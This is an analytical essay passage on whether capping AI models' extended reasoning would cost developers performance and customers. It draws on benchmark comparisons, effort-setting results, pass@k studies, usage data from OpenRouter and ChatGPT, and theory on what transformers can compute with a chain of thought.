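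Hybrid models allow a more direct test, because the same model can be run with reasoning on and off. The company Artificial Analysis (2026) often tests them both ways. Its Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks into one score, and the latest version, from October 2026, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions.

*Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* gives results for Gemini 3 Flash, and *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* gives results for Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score with reasoning comes from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026). Its score without reasoning comes from Dataconomy's *DeepSeek V4 Pro (Non-reasoning)* (2026), which republishes Artificial Analysis' data.

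| Model | Tested | Score with reasoning | Score without | Tokens with reasoning | Tokens without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Late 2025 | 71 | 55 | 160 million | 7.4 million |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 70 | 60 | 48 million | not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 52 | 39 | 190 million | 14 million |

The DeepSeek scores come from a later version of the index and can't be compared with the other two. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 in January 2026, Opus 4.5 fell from 70 to 49 although the model had not changed. The Decoder reports that this version dropped three older tests, including the 2025 AIME and the LiveCodeBench programming problems. Long reasoning helps most with problems of that kind, so the older index may have exaggerated the value of long reasoning for general work. V4 Pro still lost a quarter of its score on the newer index.

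A drop of 10 or 13 points was enough to put these models behind older or cheaper ones. Without reasoning, Opus 4.5 fell from a tie for second place to below Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's mid-priced model, which scored 63. V4 Pro without reasoning fell below both DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, which scored 42, and V4 Flash at maximum effort, which scored 47 with less than a fifth as many parameters. V4 Flash wrote 240 million tokens to reach that score, but its tokens are so cheap that the whole test cost $113, compared with $1,071 for V4 Pro with reasoning.

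A more recent comparison tested practical work. GDPval-AA sets models professional tasks that they carry out over many turns with software tools, and rates the results on the Elo scale used in chess. On its June 2026 leaderboard, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 4.7 a rating of 1753 with reasoning and 1677 without. By the usual Elo formula, a gap of 76 points means that the reasoning version would win about 61% of head-to-head comparisons:

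1 / (1 + 10^(−76/400)) ≈ 0.61

The advantage is real but modest, and the margin of error on the higher rating alone is about 40 points. The reasoning version also ran at maximum effort while the other ran at high effort, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

There is good reason to expect a smaller difference in this kind of work, because an agent without a thinking phase can still run a command, read the result and use it to choose the next command. Each step depends on the last, so the model is still deliberating, with its intermediate results in files and tool outputs instead of a chain of thought. A rule that limited only the thinking before an answer would not restrict this deliberation.

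Comparing a model's reasoning and non-reasoning modes overstates the loss from giving up reasoning if the developer trained the model mainly to work with reasoning on. But the model keeps what it learned from reasoning training even in non-reasoning mode, so the comparison leaves out what a developer would lose by giving up that training too. If Epoch AI's split is roughly right, that further loss would be large.

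### More thinking, smaller gains

Many proposals would cap reasoning instead of banning it. Effort settings give some idea of how much a cap would reduce performance, because they vary how much a single model thinks. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 at all five of its settings in September 2026. From low effort to maximum, the number of tokens the model wrote grew 11-fold, from 13.1 million to 143.7 million, and its score rose from 58 to 66. The last step, from extra-high effort to maximum, added one point and raised the cost of each task from $2.72 to $3.76.

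Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* compares two models across the same settings. It uses a slightly later version of the index, on which all the scores are lower and the tasks cost more.

| Effort | Fable 5.1 score | Fable 5.1 cost per task | Opus 5 score | Opus 5 cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 47 | $2.37 | 39 | $1.10 |
| Medium | 49 | $2.98 | 45 | $2.19 |
| High | 51 | $3.91 | 48 | $3.61 |
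| Extra high | 53 | $5.98 | 50 | $4.88 |
| Maximum | 53 | $7.63 | 51 | $5.86 |

For Opus 5, the first step up in effort costs $1.09 and adds six points, while the last costs $0.98 and adds one. Fable 5.1 shows no gain from its last step, though rounding may hide a small one. Over the whole range, Opus 5 gains 12 points and Fable 5.1 only 6, for a similar increase in tokens. At least on this test, Fable 5.1 is the better model and depends less on long thinking. At low effort, it beats Opus 5 at medium effort for about the same cost.

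So a cap that removed only the longest reasoning would reduce quality only slightly, but it could still lower a developer's rank. When Fable 5.1 came out, Opus 5 scored 63 on the index, Fable 5 scored 62, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 each scored 61. If Anthropic alone had accepted a cap at the low setting, its new model would have scored 58, behind all four.

Under a common cap of 13.1 million tokens or more, by contrast, Fable 5.1 would have kept or shared first place. This follows from Artificial Analysis's finding that for every model variant scoring above GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort, some setting of Fable 5.1 scored at least as high with no more tokens. These scores illustrate how a shared penalty differs from a unilateral one, though rank on an index is not the same as market share.

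The number of tokens needed for a given score also falls over time. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 matched GPT-5.1 on the index using 48 million tokens, compared with 81 million for GPT-5.1. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra equalled GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 61 with fewer tokens, and that it needed a third as many on a separate index of coding work. A fixed cap on tokens would therefore restrict models less each year on tasks of a given difficulty.

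Tokens are an imperfect measure of deliberation. OpenAI charges two and a half times as much per token for Astra as for Sol. If the price is higher partly because Astra's network is larger, Astra may do within each token some of the computation that Sol spread over many. A developer under a token cap would have strong reason to fit even more computation into each token, or even to build models whose reasoning never appears in writing.

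### Tasks that gain little

Epoch AI compared matching reasoning and non-reasoning models on every benchmark in its collection for which it had scores from both. Reasoning models did essentially no better on about a tenth of the benchmarks, and they improved on most of the rest by more than five percentage points. The benchmarks with little improvement included GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative fiction. OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview was barely better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing.

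The most likely explanation is that training requires checkable answers, and nobody has a reliable automatic test for an engaging story. Images may be a separate difficulty. But both explanations have exceptions. On AidanBench, which asks for creative answers to open-ended questions, several reasoning models outscored GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4.5 with more compute and people admired its writing. Reasoning models also do better on VPCT, an image-based test.

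A tenth is probably too low for ordinary work. Benchmark builders prefer questions with definite answers because those are easy to mark, and reasoning models are best at those questions. Epoch AI makes this point about its own collection.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence on images in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 prompts that people find easy and tested 18 models on them. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

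Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped far less with these than with errors involving text and symbols. If a model misreads a picture, a longer chain of thought may only build on that mistake. On text questions, working through the problem again can catch the error.

The exam is weak evidence of how often reasoning fails to help in general, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong. This excluded questions that reasoning had already made easy for all five.

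In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answer 161 questions about scientific images and can use software to inspect them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 60% right and GPT-6.1 Sol got 59%, but Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question. Models often failed even after inspecting an image at length. The result shows that one model can do about as well as another with far fewer tool calls, but because the models differ, we can't tell whether Sonnet would have done as well with fewer.

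### Many attempts by an untrained model

A more basic challenge concerns what reasoning training does. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and gave each of them many attempts at every problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is

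1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model, which has had no reinforcement learning, solves each one 5% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 60% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5% to 30%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only the first. Training has made the model far more useful to someone who asks once, but has reduced the range of problems it can solve.

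Yue and colleagues found this pattern in almost all their experiments. In mathematics, they tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion on six benchmarks. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model outscored its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Results on programming and visual problems were similar.

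A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the answer, so the researchers read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of the 25 questions they checked. On the AIME, it had one for five of six, leaving out an ambiguous case. Those samples are small, but the programming results also suggest that the model was not just guessing, since a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of unit tests.

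These results don't show that models can do without long reasoning. The base models also wrote chains of thought, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per response, and the chains that solved the hardest AIME problems tended to be long and to revisit earlier steps. The experiment does cast doubt on whether reinforcement learning taught the models anything new. The researchers' interpretation is that it made the models better at finding solutions on the first try that they could already produce occasionally.

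That would matter for a limit on reasoning training. A developer that gave up the training could in principle get the answers back by sampling the base model repeatedly, but it would have to pay for 128 answers instead of one and then work out which was right. A program can do that for code with good tests or for a formal proof, but someone would have to read all 128 answers if the task were to write a business plan. Yue and colleagues say they chose pass@k to study the boundaries of a model's ability, not its practical usefulness.

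They also found that distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, can get past the boundary. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1 performed well above its base model no matter how many attempts both had. A developer that renounced reinforcement learning could therefore still gain some of its benefits if it could obtain the reasoning of a model from a rival that used the method.

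*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the main finding. It argues that training can go beyond the base model if problems are presented in a planned order, called a curriculum. Order might matter partly because, under DeepSeek's scoring formula, a model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 attempts fail, since they all score the same. Training on easier problems first could improve the model enough that an occasional attempt at the hard one succeeds.

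Yue and colleagues suggested that larger training runs, better exploration and practice over many turns might produce new abilities, but they did not test whether more training would eventually overtake the base model. Their programming model was trained on only 12,000 problems. Their evidence that the base model already contained the trained model's solutions comes partly from an analysis of responses to two AIME problems. Leading developers have since greatly increased reinforcement learning and moved much of it to long tasks with tools. I doubt we can infer much about what that training does now from a result on small models in early 2025.

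### Skipping the thinking

Ma, He and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether a model that has learned to reason needs to write out its thinking each time (*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, 2025). They used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. The model normally writes a long passage of thinking, with false starts and checks, before it writes a solution. The researchers filled the thinking section in advance with a sentence saying that the thinking was finished, so the model went straight to the solution.

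With no limit on length, the shortcut used between a fifth and a half as many tokens as full thinking. It did about as well as full thinking on two sets of formal theorem-proving problems. On the mathematics and programming tests, it did worse when each method had one attempt but caught up when both had many attempts.

The researchers then gave both methods equal token budgets and forced a final answer when the budget ran out. With 700 tokens on the 2023 AMC, another American mathematics competition, the model scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it. In most cases below about 3,000 tokens, the model did better without thinking. At around 3,500, it did better with thinking when it had only one attempt. In programming, however, thinking improved single-attempt results even with small budgets, probably because the model wrote almost as much without it.

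The comparison puts thinking at a disadvantage when the budget is small, because the cut-off interrupts the model's reasoning. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) shows the same effect in a model that handles images. The model scored 68.9% with thinking off on MMMU, a benchmark of questions that combine text and pictures, while its score with thinking on depended on the budget.

| Thinking budget (tokens) | MMMU accuracy |
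|---|---|
| None | 68.9% |
| About 1,000 | 61.6% |
| About 2,000 | 67.7% |
| About 4,000 | 72.3% |
| About 8,000 | 75.2% |
| About 16,000 | 76.0% |

A model trained to think at length can therefore do worse under a strict cap than with no thinking. A regulator that wanted short reasoning would do better to let developers train models for it than to cap the reasoning of existing models. Fable 5.1's score at low effort suggests that developers can make a model work well with much less thinking than its maximum.

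The shortcut still involves some deliberation. The model writes out its solution step by step, and each step can use the ones before. It mostly skips the exploring and checking. The 22-fold difference in tokens between Gemini 3 Flash's two modes is a far bigger change than the one Ma and colleagues made, so the 16-point drop doesn't contradict their result.

The researchers used the saved tokens for parallel attempts, which is the most interesting part of the experiment for premise 3, that the gain depends on the planning a limit would forbid. In theorem proving, they had the model write many short solutions and used a proof checker to find a valid one. This beat the standard method, with a seventh of the delay and a quarter of the tokens. On some problems without a checker, choosing the model's most confident answer also worked well. The researchers had replaced much of the model's own trial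 and error with a simple selection procedure that they could inspect.

But the model had already been trained on R1's long chains of thought when it was told to skip such reasoning. A Qwen model of the same size and design, without that training, did much worse at theorem proving and on the AIME. A developer that had never trained a model on long reasoning, from its own models or anyone else's, could not expect the same results from skipping it.

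## What customers use, pay for and switch off

Customers will pay for higher scores only if they notice the difference and think it worth the price and the wait. Premise 2, that longer reasoning gives results customers pay for, therefore needs evidence about what people do with these models. The main records come from a marketplace for programmers, OpenAI's business customers and ChatGPT, and they support different conclusions.

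### Counting tokens

OpenRouter lets programmers send requests to more than 300 models from over 60 providers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of over 100 trillion tokens that passed through the service, mainly from November 2024 to November 2025. Reasoning models handled a negligible share of the tokens in early 2025 and more than half by the end of the period.

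That figure covers every token that a reasoning model read or wrote, so it is far larger than the amount of reasoning. Suppose a programmer pastes in 20,000 tokens of code and asks where the bug is. The model thinks for 300 tokens and answers in 100, and all 20,400 tokens count. By late 2025 the average request on OpenRouter contained over 6,000 tokens of input, and the average response was about 400 tokens. The 400 include any reasoning, so reasoning can't have made up more than about 6% of the traffic. Responses had nearly tripled in length, from about 150 tokens, and the researchers attributed the increase mostly to reasoning.

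Customers can also move to a reasoning model without wanting the reasoning. By late 2025 the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reason, so anyone who kept up with the latest releases ended up with a reasoning model. If the count includes hybrid models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which uses extended thinking only when the customer turns it on, some of those tokens involved no extended reasoning at all. The most popular reasoning model was xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Grok 4 Fast and OpenAI's free-to-download gpt-oss-120b were also in the top group. Developers offered all of these except Gemini 2.5 Pro as quick or cheap, so even customers who chose reasoning models seem to have cared a good deal about price and delay.

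Programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens to more than half during the year. A programming request often contains over 20,000 tokens of input, so it adds many times as much to the token count as a short chat. The data leave out ChatGPT, most large companies' direct contracts and models that people run on their own computers.

The researchers also have a financial interest. Two of the five, including the lead author, work for Andreessen Horowitz, which co-led a $40 million investment in OpenRouter that OpenRouter (2025) announced in June. The other three work for OpenRouter. There is no particular reason to doubt their token counts, but those counts alone can't support their conclusion that reasoning models are "becoming the default path for real workloads."

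By 2026 the market was much larger and had different leaders. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Sacra, 2026) puts OpenRouter's traffic in June 2026 at about 250 trillion tokens a month, with more than half going to open models from Chinese companies. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that models with downloadable weights accounted for 69.1% of the tokens in one week, counting only models that the data identify by name. None of these figures measures how long the models reasoned. Repeating the 2025 count now would probably reveal little about demand, because nearly every leading model can reason and the share would be close to 100% whatever customers wanted.

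### A 320-fold increase

*The state of enterprise AI* (OpenAI, December 2025) reported that organisations using OpenAI's API consumed about 320 times as many reasoning tokens, on average, as they had a year earlier. The company took this as a sign that customers were building more intelligent models into their products.

Twelve months earlier, OpenAI had been selling reasoning models for only two or three months, and the full version of o1 was just coming out. Almost any successful product grows by an enormous multiple when measured from so soon after its launch. An organisation could also grow 320-fold, from 10,000 reasoning tokens a month to 3.2 million, and still spend next to nothing on reasoning.

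The multiple also combines several kinds of growth. If an organisation sends 8 times as many requests, directs 10 times as large a share of them to reasoning models, and gets 4 times as much thinking for each one, its reasoning tokens rise by

8 × 10 × 4 = 320

These three factors are invented, but only the tenfold one would represent a shift in preference towards reasoning. The eightfold one is growth in AI use generally, and the fourfold one could come from a model change the customer never asked for. A few very large users can also raise an average. Nearly 200 organisations had each processed more than a trillion tokens through OpenAI's API, over 100 times the 10 billion needed to be among its 9,000 heaviest users.

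OpenAI's figures for individual workers are easier to interpret. Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise at least once a month, 14% had never used reasoning, compared with 1% of daily users. Most office workers with access had therefore tried it, though some may have used it only once. OpenAI also surveyed workers and found that those who reported saving more than ten hours a week used eight times as many credits as those who reported saving no time. People whose jobs suit AI will both use it more and save more time, so we can't infer from this what reasoning contributed.

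### The ChatGPT router

The closest thing to a field test of ordinary people's demand for reasoning took place in ChatGPT. Until August 2025, users who wanted reasoning had to pick a reasoning model from a menu. After that, GPT-5's router switched to reasoning automatically when a question seemed to need it (Fortune, 2025).

Altman published figures on the effect within days, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%. Among subscribers to Plus, which costs $20 a month, it rose from 7% to 24%. Willison concluded from these figures that very few people had ever used the menu to upgrade from GPT-4o.

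The router was only one cause of the increase. Particle.news' *OpenAI Partially Rolls Back GPT-5, Restores GPT-4o for Subscribers* reports that OpenAI raised the limit for paying users to 3,000 reasoning requests a week at around the same time. Some people were also trying out a famous new product, and Altman's figures don't separate users who chose reasoning from those the router switched to it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that OpenAI soon let users choose modes manually again, although Altman expected most people to stay with the automatic mode.

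On a typical day, 93% of Plus subscribers didn't ask for a reasoned answer, even though they paid nothing extra for one within their limits. They may have been saving a limited allowance, or had no hard question that day, or disliked waiting. Many may not have known what the model menu was for. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that most users don't know ChatGPT contains different models, and that those who do often can't tell which one suits their question. If ignorance had been the main obstacle, people should have welcomed a router that chose for them.

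OpenAI ended automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan than Plus, on December 11, 2025. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give maximizing choice as the reason. The Decoder, citing WIRED, reports that the router behind this switching had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning could take minutes, according to a person familiar with the matter. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

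This is the best evidence that more reasoning can drive customers away, but it is weak. The claim about daily users comes from one anonymous source, with no figure for the drop and no published comparison with people who didn't have the router. At least three things could have led OpenAI to the same decision.

**Waiting time.** OpenAI has repeatedly acted as though delay is a serious problem, even for people who asked for reasoning. It added a button that lets users interrupt the thinking and get an answer. In January 2026 it shortened the standard thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking, saying that users preferred faster responses, and in February it shortened it slightly again. The January change also cut the Extended setting by mistake. OpenAI restored that setting, so it evidently thought some users wanted the longer thinking time. In April it introduced Fast answers, which respond to common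 factual questions without consulting the user's past chats. Since October, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while it is still thinking, which shortens the wait without reducing the deliberation.

Reasoned answers cost OpenAI more to serve, and free users pay nothing for them. Gizmodo presented the router rollback as a way to save money. OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro, which fits this explanation, but it might also have done so because paying customers are more patient or ask harder questions. In August 2026 OpenAI gave free and Go users unlimited text chats and a new Think button, both running on Luna, the cheapest model in its family. Offering these users the button while leaving thinking off by default weakens the cost explanation somewhat, though a button that people must press costs less than a system that decides for them.

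**Preference for the answers themselves.** Perhaps people liked the quick answers just as much. The router evidence can't settle this, because everyone who got a reasoned answer also had to wait for it. Comparing finished answers would be fairer. When OpenAI launched o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer, it asked expert reviewers to compare the two. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that the reviewers preferred o3-pro in every category, including writing. They presumably judged the answers without waiting for them. But they were experts, both models reasoned, and OpenAI chose the test, so the result may not apply to ordinary users making everyday requests, such as asking for a recipe.

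Many casual users would most likely accept a better answer if it arrived just as quickly, but don't think the improvement is worth a wait of a minute or two. A developer might lose nothing by limiting how long a model thinks for these users. According to the anonymous account, OpenAI had already lost some of its daily users because its models reasoned more.

OpenAI's handling of conversations that show signs of acute distress suggests that training can sometimes replace reasoning. For a time, its router sent these conversations to reasoning models. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had trained GPT-5 Instant to handle them just as well, and it began sending them to that model so that people would get help sooner.

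On September 14, 2026, OpenAI withdrew automatic switching from the Plus and Pro plans too, without giving a reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* and the release notes describe the choices available in late October.

| Plan | Does ChatGPT add thinking automatically? | What the customer can select |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | No | Instant or Think |
| Plus | No | Instant, Medium or High |
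| Pro | No | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High or Pro |
| Business | Yes, if a setting is on | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High or Pro |

In June 2026, nearly two years after o1-preview, OpenAI called GPT-5.5 Instant, which it markets for speed, its most-used model in ChatGPT. The model may still reason briefly, as GPT-5.1 Instant did, so some of that use may involve reasoning.

### The protest over GPT-4o

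When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o, which had no reasoning mode. Many subscribers objected, and VentureBeat reported the following week that OpenAI had restored the model for all paying users. OpenAI retired it for good in February 2026. People then protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes one protester who called the model "a vital accessibility aid".

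These subscribers mainly objected to a change in manner rather than to reasoning. According to OpenAI (2026), those who complained liked GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, and some needed time to move creative work to another model. Slower responses were among the early complaints about GPT-5, so delay may have played some part, but anyone who only wanted quick answers could get them from GPT-5's own fast model. OpenAI responded by changing the manner of its later models and letting users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm. A developer could still offer the manner these subscribers wanted under a limit on deliberation.

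OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. But free users could not choose it, as PCMag's *OpenAI Kills GPT-4o, the Model That Praised Everyone to a Fault* points out. If, say, 5% of users had paid plans, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. Those users also had to select an old model over a new default. Altman's figure of "under 1%" for free users of reasoning before GPT-5 has a similar weakness, because it also measures how many people would leave a default. These low figures therefore don't prove that hardly anyone liked GPT-4o or had a use for reasoning.

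The episode matters more for premise 4, the claim that a developer giving up the gain from reasoning would fall behind its rivals by about the same amount. Some customers were so attached to a model that they campaigned for it months after better-scoring models had replaced it. A developer that accepted a limit could keep customers like these, although there seem to be few of them.

### What people pay for

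ChatGPT subscribers pay a flat fee, but companies that sell models through an API usually charge by the token. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* explains that customers usually pay for thinking tokens as well as answer tokens, even when the developer hides the thinking. At an illustrative $10 per million output tokens, a 500-token answer costs half a cent, or 5 cents if the model first thinks for 4,500 tokens. A customer who knows this and leaves thinking on must expect it to be worth at least the extra 4.5 cents. This is much better evidence of demand than a flat subscription, although it's weaker where a developer turns thinking on by default or doesn't let customers turn it off.

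OpenAI's subscriptions charge more for access to longer thinking. Plus subscribers can select High, but individuals need a Pro plan, at $100, $200 or $500 a month, to select Extra High or Pro. The Pro plans include so much else that their prices can't be used to measure demand for thinking alone. When OpenAI introduced the $100 plan in April 2026, it said the plan was built for long, intensive sessions with Codex, its coding agent. In October it doubled the allowance for Codex and for Work, its agent for office tasks, on the $100 and $500 plans, and dropped a planned cut on the $200 plan. OpenAI seems to believe that its highest-paying customers care most about how much work they can hand to agents.

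Customers also care about speed. The $500 plan is the only Pro plan that includes Ultrafast, a faster service for GPT-6 Astra. So the main feature that OpenAI reserves for its most expensive plan is speed rather than more thinking, though a programmer running several agents may need both.

Aubakirova and colleagues calculated the average price per token that OpenRouter's customers paid for each model, counting tokens both read and written, after discounts for repeated input. The usage column below shows each model's usage as a percentage of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, converted from their logarithmic figures.

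| Model | Extended reasoning | Price per million tokens | Usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Optional | $1.96 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Optional | $1.94 | 93% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | $0.15 | 65% |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | No | $0.39 | 48% |
| GPT-4 | No | $34.07 | 0.05% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Yes | $34.97 | 0.04% |

Customers bought more of the Claude models than of Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though the Claude models cost about 13 times as much, so clearly many customers will pay for quality. But two of the four popular models had no extended reasoning, and customers bought very little of GPT-5 Pro, which reasons the longest of the models compared. GPT-5 Pro had only recently come out, and GPT-4 sold just as poorly at a similar price, so price probably deterred customers more than slowness did.

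Across all the models, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage, and the researchers conclude that demand is not very sensitive to price. If so, a developer that accepted a limit could not easily win customers back with a discount. But this comparison is between different models, and the expensive ones are usually better. A customer who buys Claude at $2 instead of a weak model at 5 cents may still switch at once to an equally good rival at $1. Measuring price sensitivity would require changing the price of one model and seeing how its customers respond.

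Events in 2026 suggest that price matters more than the study implied. According to Sacra, developers are increasingly replacing expensive frontier models with cheaper open ones for easier tasks, and OpenRouter's revenue per token has fallen by about 60% as a result. Aubakirova and colleagues had predicted a shift like this because they expected customers to become more sensitive to price as models became more alike in quality. Customers who switch to cheaper models don't necessarily give up deliberation, and some may be buying more of it than before. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which leads the growth of Chinese models on OpenRouter, can reason at length for very little money.

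Prices below cost make this evidence harder to interpret. xAI gave away its coding model for a period in 2025, when it was becoming the most popular reasoning model on OpenRouter. OpenAI has repeatedly offered temporary increases in Codex usage, and it exempted its new personal agents from usage limits for their first month. Suppose a subscriber pays $100 a month and uses computation that costs $150. The service is worth at least $100 to that person, but the developer would have to charge $150 to find out whether it is worth its full cost. If many customers would leave at that price, some of today's demand for reasoning depends on investors' money. A limit would then reduce developers' profits by less than one would expect from their usage figures, and could even save them money.

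### Demand by type of customer

Programmers and people who use agents provide the strongest support for premise 2. Anthropic received more than 60% of OpenRouter customers' spending on programming for most of the period studied, at prices well above those of many rivals, although this comparison leaves out xAI. Programming and technology made up over 80% of the use of Anthropic's models. An unknown share of this spending went to agents that deliberated through their tool calls with thinking off, so a limit that covered tool use would hurt these customers more than a limit on thinking alone.

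These customers can also be loyal. About 40% of the people who first used Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in their fifth month, while most groups of new users shrank much faster. Aubakirova and colleagues think people stay with the first model that solves a problem they couldn't solve before, because they then build their systems around it. The same thing happened in July 2024 with GPT-4o mini, which was cheap for its time and didn't reason. Customers evidently stayed for a new ability at an acceptable price, and in 2025 reasoning was one of the main ways to provide it.

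In other business work, demand depends on the task. Technology companies use OpenAI's API mostly for assistants and search inside their own products, followed by automated workflows, coding, customer support and data analysis. A company can pay for long reasoning to analyse a contract and use a small, quick model to sort its email. The growth of cheap models on OpenRouter suggests that many companies do something like this. Premise 2 probably holds for the harder part of their work, but there are no good public figures for how much they spend on it.

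Telephone support leaves little time for deliberation. OpenAI reports that even brief pauses can lead callers to hang up or ask for a human. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, built a telephone agent on an OpenAI service designed for fast speech. It cut the agent's delay by 48%, and the agent now resolves 53% of calls by itself. ChatGPT's voice feature allows time for deliberation by having one model keep the conversation going. Since September 2026, that model has been able to call on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra when a question needs a search or harder reasoning.

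Roleplay is a large part of the market, but it offers little evidence that customers want deliberation. People who use models for roleplay and storytelling accounted for about half of all tokens sent to open models on OpenRouter, and their total use nearly equalled that of programmers. They want a model that stays in character, remembers the story and refuses little. Reasoning hardly improved creative fiction in the experiments, and there's no sign in the usage data that these customers seek it out. DeepSeek served many of them with both V3 and its reasoning model, R1, so they may well have used a reasoning model without caring that it was one.

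For casual users of ChatGPT, the evidence is mostly against the premise. OpenAI gave hundreds of millions of people free automatic reasoning, withdrew it after four months, and hasn't restored it even though it now has a much cheaper model. Some of these users press Think for hard questions and would miss it. But customers who run coding agents and other long tasks would react most strongly to a limit on reasoning, and though they are a smaller group, they spend far more per person. A developer that accepted a limit when its competitors didn't could therefore keep most of its users and still lose much of its revenue.

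## Whether extended reasoning involves planning

Customers who pay for long reasoning are paying for results, and most can't tell how the model reached them. Premise 3 is a claim about the method, namely that the gain depends on planning rather than on routine work such as keeping track of a sum.

### What a single pass can't do

A network runs its layers in order. Each layer processes all the tokens read so far in parallel, using only the output of the layer below. A calculation that depends on the result of another must therefore happen in a higher layer.

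Suppose a text lists 1,000 numbered boxes, and each box after the first holds a slip with the number of an earlier box. The task is to find where you end up if you start at box 12 and follow four slips. Box 12 holds 9, box 9 holds 7, box 7 holds 4 and box 4 holds 2, so the answer is 2. A model with a chain of thought can write "9, 7, 4, 2". Each number takes one lookup, and the model can write one number for each slip it follows.

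A model that answers at once must make all the jumps inside its layers, but it can make more than one jump per layer. In the first layer, it can copy the 7 in box 9 to box 12 and the 2 in box 4 to box 7. In the second layer, it can copy that 2 from box 7 to box 12, which covers four jumps from the start. Every further layer doubles the distance, so k layers can cover 2^k jumps, and ten could cover 1,024. Since the number of layers is fixed, this method always fails beyond some number of jumps.

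Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove general results of this kind about the transformer, the design behind most current language models. They consider yes-or-no questions about an input of length n, and ask which ones a transformer can answer if it may first write t intermediate tokens. Leaving out logarithmic factors on the right, they show that

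TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. CoT(t) is the set that some transformer can solve with t tokens of chain of thought. The left half means that a transformer can imitate t steps of any Turing machine by writing t tokens. The right half sets an upper limit on the problems a transformer can solve with those tokens.

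| Length of the chain of thought | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve |
| About log n tokens | At most slightly more |
| About n tokens | Also any problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading the input once |
| A polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

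For an input of 1,000 tokens, a chain of ten tokens would add little to what a transformer can compute. With a chain of about a thousand tokens, it could track a machine through a thousand changes of state, and with about a million, it could work out whether any route connects two points in a network of one-way streets.

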